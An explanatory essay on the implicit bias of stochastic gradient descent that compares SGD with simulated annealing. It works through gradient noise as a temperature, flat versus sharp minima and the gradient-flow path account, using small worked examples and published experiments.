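# Which solutions stochastic gradient descent finds, and whether it works like simulated annealing

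## Background: many solutions fit the data, and training picks one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the parameters in small steps, each against the gradient of the error on a random batch of examples. A large network can usually fit its examples with many different parameter settings, called solutions, which can behave very differently on new inputs. Each run of SGD ends at one solution. Researchers disagree about what determines which one, including whether SGD works like simulated annealing, an older search method that combines random moves with slow cooling.

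### The update rule

Write θ for the list of all the parameters and f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x. The training set has n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. The loss L(θ) is the average, over all n examples, of some measure of the gap between f(xᵢ; θ) and yᵢ. Its gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step the other way lowers the loss. SGD takes steps of this kind but computes each one from a batch Bₜ instead of from all the data:

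θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here L(θ; B) is the average loss over the batch B, η is the learning rate, and the batch size is the number of examples in B.

In this procedure, the starting point θ₀ and the choice of examples for each batch are random. The programmer usually draws the entries of θ₀ from a bell curve centred on zero. Together, the starting point and the batches determine every later step, apart from rounding errors, though many training recipes add more randomness, for instance by cropping images at random. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on all the training data. It averages to zero over the possible batches and shrinks as the batches grow.

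Much of the theory studies training without the noise. If every step uses the whole training set and the step size η shrinks towards zero, the parameters follow a smooth curve with dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and only the starting point is random. This limit is called gradient flow, and it is popular because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). In practice, most large models are now trained with relatives of SGD such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each parameter, and results about plain SGD do not necessarily apply to them.

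Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value. They say training is still hard to understand because the network, the data, the loss and the update rule interact in a space with one dimension per parameter.

### Why the data leave the choice open

Suppose the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Any pair of parameters that adds up to 2 fits this example perfectly. But on the new input (1, −1), the pair (2, 0) gives 2, the pair (1, 1) gives 0 and the pair (0, 2) gives −2. The training example gives no reason to prefer any of the three. An overparameterised network, one with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, also has many solutions that fit the training data but give different predictions on new inputs,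 and it has far more parameters that can vary.

Real image classifiers can express solutions that fit the training data but fail on new images, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on it with the same settings they had used for the true labels. One was a small version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained without any explicit penalty on complexity. It reached 100% training accuracy with both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is about what guessing would give. Fitting the random labels took longer only by a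 small constant factor.

The network, the optimiser and the number of parameters were the same in both runs, so none of these alone can explain why the first run generalised. This was a problem for classical learning theory, which derives its guarantees from limits on what a class of models can fit, because those guarantees become vacuous if the class can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input dimensions.

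The experiment shows that the network can memorise random labels, but leaves open whether bad solutions also exist for the true labels. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) shows that they do, and that SGD can find them. The researchers first trained networks on randomly labelled, partly blanked-out copies of the images, then used the result as the starting point for normal training with the correct labels. With plain SGD, a ResNet18 (another common image classifier) fitted the CIFAR10 training set perfectly from both this pretrained start and an ordinary random one. Its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the pretrained one. The pretrained network moved a distance of only about 0.2, relative to the size of its final parameters, against 0.95 for the ordinary run, which suggests that SGD changed the bad solution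 just enough to fit the correct labels.

Adding randomly altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, both standard techniques, nearly closed the gap between the two starts, which ended at 94.7% and 94.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit penalties contribute much more to good generalisation than is usually recognised. The earlier experiment is evidence against a strong version of this claim, because its network did quite well from an ordinary start without a penalty, and adding a weight penalty improved it by only 0.3 percentage points. The two results are consistent if SGD finds decent solutions on its own from a typical start but cannot move a network out of a bad region.

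An implicit bias is a preference among equally well-fitting solutions that comes from the training procedure and isn't written into the loss. SGD is usually described as favouring simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think this description hides a gap. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, and a theorem connects it to generalisation. The newer explanations call an individual solution simple because, for example, its weights are small, and then appeal to Occam's razor without a theorem to back it. Linear models look like a partial exception, because Vardi cites standard bounds that tie small norms or wide margins to good generalisation in these models. He considers it unclear whether the known bounds for deep nonlinear networks are tight enough to explain what happens in practice. An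 account of what SGD selects therefore still needs to explain why that selection should match regularities in the world.

### The function and the representation

Training determines both which function the network computes, meaning which output it gives for each possible input, and how it computes that function. A representation is the pattern of activity inside the network for an input, and a feature is a property of the input that the pattern encodes.

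In the example with w₁ + w₂ = 2, the competing solutions were different functions, but solutions can also differ internally while computing the same function. In f(x) = w₂w₁x, where w₁x is the activity of a hidden unit, the settings w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 give the same output for every x. No test of the outputs can distinguish them, even though the hidden activity differs tenfold.

Networks with more hidden units have far more freedom than this. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of best-fitting solutions for linear networks with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. As a demonstration, they took a network that assigns items to places in a hierarchy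 and chose weights that still solve the task but make the items' hidden patterns, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues studied what would force the hidden layer to reflect the task. They compared representations by their similarity matrix, which records how alike the hidden patterns are for each pair of inputs. Among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data determine this matrix completely. Requiring robustness to noise in the parameters has the same effect, but requiring good generalisation or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear ones pointed the same way. Even a complete explanation of why SGD finds functions that generalise would therefore not explain the representations it learns.

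Another example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each picture was the output of a small network that turned the coordinates of a pixel into a colour. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rewrote the network behind a picture of a skull as ordinary layers, then trained the same architecture from fresh random weights with SGD to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some single weights control something recognisable, such as how far the mouth opens. In the SGD network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers of what Kumar and colleagues call patchwork, and changing one weight distorts the picture meaninglessly. The comparison shows that both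 kinds of solution exist. It doesn't show how often SGD produces the messy kind on larger tasks, because only a few pictures were analysed in this depth and the bred network had a long history of human selection behind it.

How different two networks are inside also depends on how one compares them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that networks with similar outputs generally cannot be expected to have similar representations. Researchers disagree, for example, about networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2. According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), small networks learn it by at least two different algorithms. One places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, and the other uses the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle. Which algorithm a network learns can switch abruptly with its width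 and with the strength of its attention, the component that mixes information between positions in the input. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the distinction. They grouped all the neurons that take part in one representation, studied each group as a single geometric object across hundreds of circuits, and found that the supposedly different networks use equivalent representations and the same algorithm. Counting the solutions SGD finds therefore requires stating when two networks count as the same solution.

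### Simulated annealing

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi named the method in *Optimization by simulated annealing* (1983), after the slow cooling that lets a solid settle into a low-energy arrangement. It looks for the state with the lowest cost, where a state could be a delivery route and its cost the length of the route. From the current state, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Propose a random small change.
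2. If the change lowers the cost, accept it.
3. If the change raises the cost by an amount D, accept it with probability exp(−D/T), where T is the temperature, and otherwise stay put.
4. Lower T slightly and go back to the start.

The third step lets the search climb out of a local minimum, a state that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. For D = 1, the search accepts an uphill move with probability 0.37 at T = 1 and about 0.00005 at T = 0.1. At the lower temperature, such a move takes about 22,000 attempts on average.

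If the temperature T stays constant, then under mild conditions the search settles into an equilibrium where the probability of each state is proportional to exp(−cost/T). This is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics. At a very low temperature, nearly all the probability is on the states of lowest cost, so a sample from the equilibrium would almost certainly solve the problem. But the time needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially as T falls. Annealing is meant to avoid this delay by starting at a high temperature and staying close to equilibrium as T is lowered.

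*Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (Hajek, 1988) proves exactly how slow the cooling must be. Under the schedule T = c/log(1 + t), where t counts the steps, the probability of being at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d, the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) explains this condition in terms of equilibrium. Near temperature T, the search needs about exp(d/T) steps to reach equilibrium, and the schedule keeps it near that temperature for about exp(c/T) steps. If c is smaller than d, the search gets a vanishing fraction of the time it needs as T falls, so it drops out of equilibrium and can stay stuck in a local minimum.

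Such cooling is extremely slow. With c = 1, reaching T = 0.1 takes about 22,000 steps and reaching T = 0.05 takes about 485 million. Practitioners usually multiply T by a constant a little below 1 at each step instead. With a constant of 0.99, T falls from 1 to 0.1 in about 230 steps, but the guarantee no longer holds. That guarantee has little practical value. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis observe that the constants in the analysis are so large that it cannot even show annealing to be better than checking every state in turn. On real problems, annealing had mixed results. It did well at splitting some kinds of graph in two but consistently lost to the best specialised method for the travelling salesman problem.

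SGD resembles simulated annealing in that both move partly at random, and people commonly lower the learning rate during training much as annealing lowers the temperature. But SGD has no acceptance test, so it takes every step computed from the batch gradient, including those that raise the loss on the full data. The annealing guarantee is also only about reaching the lowest cost, which doesn't distinguish the two ResNet18 networks at 84.8% and 56.0%, since both fitted their training data perfectly. An annealer at equilibrium is equally likely to be in any of the states with the same cost, so the kind of solution it returned would depend on how many states of each kind there were.

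### Five accounts of the selection

Simon and colleagues consider it still unclear how training selects a good function from the enormous class that a network can express. The proposed explanations fall into five broad, overlapping groups, and more than one could be right.

- On the annealing account, gradient noise acts as a temperature, often taken to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and drives the parameters out of some low-loss regions and into others.
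- The path account gives the credit to the starting point and the gradient, which between them lead to one particular solution even when there is no noise.
- According to the hidden-penalty account, finite and noisy steps make SGD behave as if the loss contained an extra term, typically one that penalises sharp curvature.
- The volume account starts from the claim that simple solutions fill far more of parameter space than complicated ones, so that almost any method of fitting the data would tend to find them.
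- The data account traces learned features to regularities in the data themselves, which different networks pick up despite differences in architecture and training.

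## The annealing account: gradient noise as a temperature

The annealing account treats gradient noise like thermal noise. If the comparison holds, formulas from statistical physics predict how far the parameters move around a solution and which of several low-loss regions they probably occupy.

### Deriving the temperature

Take a model with a single parameter θ near a minimum at θ = 0, where the loss is L(θ) = ½hθ². The number h is the curvature, and a large h means a narrow valley. The gradient on the full data is hθ. Let s be the variance of the gradient from one training example to the next, and let B from here on stand for the batch size. Averaging over B examples leaves gradient noise εₜ with variance s/B, so the SGD update becomes

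θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)θₜ − ηεₜ

The first term pulls θ towards the minimum and the second gives it a random kick. After many steps the two effects balance, and the variance V of θ stops changing. The kick is independent of the current position, so the variances add:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s/B

Since 1 − (1 − ηh)² = ηh(2 − ηh), solving for V gives

V = ηs / (Bh(2 − ηh))

This holds if ηh is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so θ diverges. With h = 1, s = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 10, the variance is about 0.0053, so θ is typically about 0.07 from the minimum.

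With this loss as the cost, the Gibbs distribution is a bell curve with variance T/h. When ηh is small, V is close to ηs/(2Bh), and the two variances agree if

T = ηs / (2B)

This is where the ratio of learning rate to batch size comes from. In the example, T is 0.005. The noise keeps the loss about T/2 above its minimum on average, whatever the curvature.

*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) compares different kinds of noise in this one-dimensional valley. A simulation of real thermal motion in steps of size η uses kicks with variance 2Tη, and its temperature stays constant as η shrinks. The kicks in SGD have variance η²s/B. Setting the two variances equal gives the same formula as before, T = ηs/(2B). SGD's temperature therefore falls to zero along with η, which makes gradient flow the zero-temperature limit of SGD.

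Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the small-step result for any number of parameters. They wanted to use SGD with a constant learning rate to sample plausible parameter settings with little computation. They assumed that the noise follows a bell curve with the same covariance everywhere near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the predicted spread closely matched the observed spread. They also found that momentum, the common practice of adding a fraction m of the previous step to the current one, multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), which is a factor of ten for the usual m = 0.9.

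Two of these assumptions fit large networks poorly. Solutions of an overparameterised network typically form connected valleys with no curvature along the floor. Setting h = 0 in the formula makes the variance infinite, so θ drifts along the floor without ever settling. Steps are also often not small. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the problem for finite steps in many dimensions. At ηh = 1 the true variance is twice the small-step estimate, and it grows without limit as ηh approaches 2. Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail early in training, while SGD is still approaching a minimum. The derivation describes SGD after it has reached a minimum, so the annealing account has to extend it to explain which minimum SGD reaches.

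### Loss against width

Suppose there are two flat-bottomed basins. The narrow one has loss 0 and width 1, and the wide one has loss 0.1 and width 10. At equilibrium, the probability of being in a basin is proportional to its width times exp(−loss/T), so the odds in favour of the wide basin are

10 × exp(−0.1/T)

At T = 0.1 the wide basin is 3.7 times as probable as the narrow one, even though its loss is higher. At T = 0.02 the narrow basin is about 15 times as probable as the wide one. The two are equally probable at T = 0.1/ln 10, or about 0.043. The more probable basin has the lower free energy, which is the loss minus T times the entropy, here the logarithm of the basin's width.

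Width matters far more in many dimensions. A basin that is only 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume, and at any temperature above about 0.01 it would be more probable than a basin with 0.1 less loss. Training a network with millions of parameters could therefore favor wide regions even at a temperature that looks negligible.

In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) derived odds of this form for curved basins, whose volume depends on the curvatures in all directions. They assumed that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that training lasts long enough to reach equilibrium, which can take exponentially long. They consider these assumptions too restrictive for the result to apply directly to real training. Their experiments are more useful evidence. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST,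 a set of clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Runs with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size ended in flatter regions and generalised better, and runs with the same ratio reached similar accuracy.

The ratio alone doesn't determine T, because T also contains s, which depends on the network and its current weights. Luo and Wang (2020) found in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* that the simple relation between the ratio and the flatness of the minimum may not hold beyond the special case that Jastrzębski and colleagues considered, in which the gradient covariance equals the curvature. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) hypothesizes a looser version of the account, which drops the formula and requires only that some effective temperature rises with the learning rate.

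Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, tested whether wider solutions are also better. They trained a network with 1,320 parameters to tell aeroplanes from cars, using only 500 images so that it could fit all of them. The loss reached zero in every run, so the solutions could differ in width but not in loss. Over 50 runs from random starts, wider solutions tended to have lower test error. SGD also found wider solutions on average than full-data gradient descent with added noise of matching strength but no correlation between parameters. This supports the claim that SGD tends to find wider solutions, but counts against treating its noise as ordinary thermal noise, which is uncorrelated. The width measurements are rough because the researchers had to discard many small curvatures they could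 not distinguish from numerical error.

### Learning-rate decay as cooling

In the formula, T is proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate during training acts as an annealing schedule. The parameters explore while T is high, then settle into whatever region they have reached once T is low. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (Smith, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017) states that "Decaying the learning rate is simulated annealing."

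If the temperature is what matters, multiplying the batch size by five should have the same effect as dividing the learning rate by five. They tested this by training an image classifier on CIFAR10 with three schedules. One cut the learning rate in steps, another raised the batch size at the same points, and a hybrid raised the batch size at first and later cut the learning rate instead. The training curves were almost identical when plotted against the number of passes through the data. If small steps were needed for their own sake, the curves should have differed. In another comparison, the usual schedule reached a median test accuracy of 94.3% in about 80,000 updates, and the growing-batch schedule reached 94.2% in about 29,000.

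The quadratic model also predicts how the gradient changes with cooling. Near the minimum, the average squared gradient is h²V, or about ηhs/(2B), so the noise variance s divided by the squared gradient is about 2B/(ηh). Halving the learning rate should double this ratio. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) reports that cutting the learning rate by some factor often raises the measured ratio by roughly the same factor.

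But the parameters stay in the wide basin only if the temperature falls too quickly for them to reach equilibrium. In the two-basin example, the wide basin holds 79% of the probability at T = 0.1, but at T = 0.01 equilibrium favours the narrow basin by about 2,200 to 1. Cooling slowly between these temperatures would let the parameters move to the narrow basin, as annealing is supposed to, while a sudden drop would leave most runs stuck in the wide one. Smith and colleagues suspect that this is why researchers have come to prefer abrupt schedules to gradual ones. If the account is right, SGD generalises well partly because it fails to find the lowest cost, which is what annealing was invented to do.

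Outside neural networks, the resemblance can be very close. Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics*, studied the problem of colouring a random graph with five colours so that no two linked nodes share one. They built the graphs around a hidden valid colouring and compared two algorithms for finding it. The Metropolis algorithm, which applies annealing's acceptance rule at a fixed temperature, succeeds on these graphs only between T = 0.454 and T = 0.491. The other algorithm imitates SGD by proposing a random recolouring and accepting it if the number of clashes doesn't rise on a random batch of the links. It found the hidden colouring with batches of 90% of the links but got stuck with 86% and with 95%.

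Angelini and colleagues then paired temperatures with batch sizes by matching the loss at which each search first levelled off. On graphs of 1,000 to 100,000 nodes, the paired searches also took the same average time to drop suddenly to the hidden colouring. This shows that batch noise can act like temperature even out of equilibrium. It is weaker evidence about training, because the SGD-like search uses no gradient and, unlike real SGD, has an acceptance test.

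### A temperature that depends on the landscape

The derivation used one number s for the noise. In a real network the noise varies with direction and with position in weight space, and Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, argue that these differences help. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until the loss had almost stopped falling, then recorded how 2,500 of its weights kept moving. For each main direction of movement, they measured the variance of the motion and the width F of the low-loss region.

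At a fixed temperature T, the variance along a direction with curvature h is T/h, so the weights should vary most in the flattest directions. Doubling the flatness F should raise the variance about fourfold. Feng and Tu instead found that the variance fell roughly as F⁻⁴, so doubling F cut it by a factor of about 16.

They explain this by noting that each batch has its own loss surface, with a minimum in a slightly different place. In a steep direction, the batches have strong gradients towards their different minima, so the gradient noise is large. In a flat direction, the gradients are weaker and the noise is smaller. Since T is proportional to s, the temperature is higher in sharp valleys than in flat ones. SGD would then tend to leave a sharp valley and stay in a flat one, even at a constant learning rate, which is why Feng and Tu call the process self-tuned annealing. They measured the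 motion, the widths and the spread of the batch minima, but only inferred that this is how SGD finds solutions that generalise. Their theory also gives an exponent of 2, while they measured about 4.

Theoretical work supports the idea that this sort of noise favours flat minima more strongly than heat would. Xie et al. (2021), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculated that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones, while descent with heat-like noise, which is equally strong in all directions, favours them only polynomially more.

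The measurements are in dispute. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that programs usually shuffle the data and use each example once before repeating any. If the parameters hardly move during one such pass, the noise over the pass adds up to zero, so later noise tends to cancel earlier noise. This makes little difference in a steep direction, because the slope removes the effect of each step's noise long before later noise can cancel it. In a flat direction the effect lasts longer than a pass, so the cancellation reduces how far the parameters wander.

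They checked this on a network with about 137,000 parameters, along its 5,000 most curved directions. The variance was roughly the same in all the steeper directions and proportional to the curvature in the flatter ones. They attribute the different pattern in Feng and Tu to artefacts of analysing a limited stretch of training. They argue that part of the apparent tuning to the landscape comes from shuffling.

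The equal variance in steep directions still fits noise that grows in proportion to curvature, because V is about ηs/(2Bh) and the noise s and curvature h then cancel. But Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the noise grows faster than the curvature. By the same formula, the weights would then vary more in sharper directions even without any artefact, so the original finding may be partly right.

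SGD has a different temperature in each direction, and under such noise the parameters can keep circulating instead of settling into a Gibbs distribution. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stochastic Gradient Descent and Inverse Variance-flatness Relation*, keep the Gibbs form by replacing the loss with a different energy function. But the two-basin odds would then depend on an energy function produced by SGD's own dynamics, so they couldn't be calculated directly from the loss.

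### Features as precipitates

So far the account has dealt with whole solutions. A comparison with chemistry extends it to the features inside them. When solutions of silver nitrate and table salt mix, silver and chloride ions form a solid, in stages:

| Stage | In the liquid | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleation, or seeding | Small clusters of ions form and dissolve, and only those above a critical size survive | Chance alignments between weights and data give many weak detectors |
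| Growth, or amplification | Ions attach quickly to the surviving clusters | The stronger detectors reduce the loss more, receive larger updates and pull ahead |
| Rearrangement, or cleanup | Small crystals dissolve into larger ones and defects disappear | Redundant detectors fade, often under a penalty on large weights, or merge into stronger ones |

The critical size exists because a cluster's surface raises its free energy while its bulk lowers it, and the bulk outweighs the surface only once the cluster is large enough. To reach that size, the cluster needs heat to carry it over a free-energy barrier of some height D, which happens at a rate roughly proportional to exp(−D/T). After that, further growth lowers its free energy. A hotter liquid has a larger critical size, so chemists often start a reaction cool, let stable clusters form and then warm it to speed up growth.

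On this reading, learning-rate warmup starts training at a low temperature. Most recipes for large models begin with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually before the long decay. The low temperature would keep noise from destroying the first weak features, the higher temperature would speed up their growth, and the final cooling would settle the details. The comparison also suggests that features can be hard to undo later because, once others have grown around an early feature, removing it means crossing a much higher barrier.

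Part of this account is based on measurements. Researchers studying grokking, where a network first memorises its examples and generalises much later, have described a similar sequence of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) cites 2021 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which the weights of many networks first moved away from their starting values faster than a random walk would, and later more slowly than one. This fits rapid growth followed by slow rearrangement. In a small language model, the local learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions, rose slowly, then quickly, and fell near the end of training.

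The rest is analogy, and it is weakest at the first stage. Nucleation is a rare event that needs heat to cross a barrier. A network's random starting weights already contain weak detectors, so there may be no barrier to cross, and the comparison includes no measured critical size for a feature. Amplification doesn't need noise either. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a unit that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead under plain gradient flow. Warmup also has a simpler explanation. Early in training, some curvatures may be so high that a normal learning rate would push ηh above 2 and make the run diverge. A direct test would hold the learning rate schedule fixed and vary the batch size only during warmup. If early features form by nucleation, more noise at that stage should destroy more of them.

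### Predictions about features, and evidence against them

The account predicts that SGD should tend to find features that are robust to small random changes in the weights. In the two-weight network from earlier, with the single training example x = 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(w₂w₁ − 1)². The curvature across the valley at any solution is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the balanced weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). At a low fixed temperature, the parameters would spend about seven times as much time near the balanced weights as near the lopsided ones, comparing equal lengths of valley. Noise could therefore make some representations of a function more likely than others. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, robustness to parameter noise was also one of the requirements that forced the hidden layer to reflect the task.

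SGD may not supply the noise that this prediction needs. There is no gradient noise with only one training example. There is also none when a network fits every example exactly under a squared-error loss, because every example's gradient is then zero, and so are s and T. The noise therefore vanishes at the solutions it is supposed to determine the choice between, although it can act earlier in training, or persist if something such as random cropping prevents a perfect fit. Researchers can also explain a preference among equivalent representations without equilibrium. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies which internal factorisation SGD finds when all of them compute the identity function, and derives its predictions from an extra loss term that penalises large batch gradients.

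The annealing account also predicts that training runs with the same temperature schedule should learn similar kinds of features, whatever learning rates and batch sizes produce that schedule. The matching curves of Smith and colleagues are consistent with this, but they compare only accuracy and loss, not the learned features. The equivalence also has limits. When the researchers raised the momentum from 0.9 to 0.98 and enlarged the batches to compensate, median accuracy fell to 93.5%, which they attributed to the slow response of the averaged gradient. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) cites work in which Fioresi and colleagues assigned each layer its own temperature and found that it depended on the settings in a more complicated way than the simple ratio.

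At equilibrium, the starting point should not matter. The strongest evidence against the annealing account is that the ResNet18 that began from memorised random labels stayed close to that bad start. Slow escape could explain this. Xie et al. calculate that the number of steps needed to leave a minimum grows exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) likewise proves that SGD tends towards flatter minima in the long run but may need exponential time to get there. But this explanation weakens the account, because if the parameters seldom cross between basins in a normal run, the equilibrium probabilities do not describe where they end up.

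Two results would be strong evidence against the account: training without gradient noise finds equally good solutions and the same features, or changing the temperature at a fixed step size makes no difference to the representations. Even if neither result held, the account would not by itself explain why features track regularities in the data. Gradient noise favours whichever solutions occupy a lot of low-loss space, and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* finds that training with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size can reach flat minima sooner and still generalise worse. The account must also assume that networks that capture real regularities occupy more low-loss space than networks that memorise.

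## The path account: the starting point and the gradient decide

In the path account, noise is secondary because gradient flow from a given starting point follows exactly one path. In simple models, researchers can calculate which solution that path leads to.

### The nearest solution

The model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on one example with input (1, 2) and target 5, fits it perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so descent can only move the weights along that direction. From (0, 0) it ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions. From (3, 0) it ends at (3.4, 0.8). In both cases the endpoint is the solution nearest to the start.

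The two solutions output 0 and 6 for the new input (2, −1). Training left these outputs unchanged from the two starting points, because moving the weights along (1, 2) doesn't affect the output for (2, −1). More generally, training doesn't change the weights in directions about which the data provide no information.

The argument also holds for many examples and random batches. Theodosis gives a short proof in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*. Each SGD update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of those inputs, and only one solution has that form. SGD therefore reaches the same solution whatever the batch noise, as long as the steps are small enough for training to converge.

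No such theorem covers deep networks, but when Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 that had already memorised random labels, it also ended at a solution close to where it started.

### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different kind of loss. Suppose each label yᵢ is +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)). If some w classifies every example correctly, doubling it lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. The predictions depend only on the direction of w, and scaling up w in any direction that classifies every example correctly brings the loss toward zero.

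Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. It is the direction of the w with the smallest sum of squares for which yᵢ w·xᵢ is at least 1 for every example.

This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks almost exponentially as its score yᵢ w·xᵢ rises. With a purely exponential loss, an example with score 1 contributes about 2.7 times as much as one with score 2. When the weights have grown fivefold, the scores are 5 and 10 and the ratio is about 148. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the updates move the boundary away from them. The starting point also stops mattering, because it is a fixed amount added to weights that keep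 growing. The gradient alone determines the final direction here, whereas in regression the starting point matters as well.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction typically falls only as 1/log t. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier can keep improving when its training loss is already tiny. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Larger weights raise the probability the network assigns to its remaining wrong answers, so the loss can rise while the error falls. But the error had already dropped from 12.4%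 to 9.1% between passes 50 and 400, before the training error reached zero, so the late widening of the margin probably explains little of this network's accuracy. The slow rate may also matter less than it seems, because Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that gradient descent reaches a large margin on most of the examples much sooner, which is enough for good generalisation.

The result holds well beyond the original setting. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that gradient descent with large constant steps still maximises the margin. According to Vardi, fully connected deep linear networks also converge to the same direction.

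For nonlinear networks the known result is weaker. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by some power of that constant. Many ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z) for an input z, are homogeneous. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss in such a network, the direction of the parameters converges to a stationary point of the margin problem. But a stationary point may not be even a local optimum. The margin is also now relative to the size of all the parameters together, which is harder to connect to what the network computes.

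### A network with two weights

Linear regression has no hidden layer, so it can't show how features develop. The two-weight network from earlier can. Write it as f(x) = abx, where ax is the hidden activity. Scale the inputs so that the average of x² is 1, and let s be the average of x times its target. Apart from a constant, the squared-error loss is then ½(s − ab)², and every pair with ab = s is a solution. Under gradient flow,

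da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b shows that a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab). Their difference, a² − b², therefore stays constant throughout training, except for drift caused by finite steps. The starting point sets this difference, which together with ab = s determines the endpoint.

For s = 1, gradient flow from a small starting point with a = b ends at (1, 1), while gradient flow from (10, 0) ends very close to (10, 0.1). These are the balanced and lopsided solutions from earlier. The annealing account relies on noise to explain why training favors one of them, but under gradient flow the starting point alone determines which one is reached.

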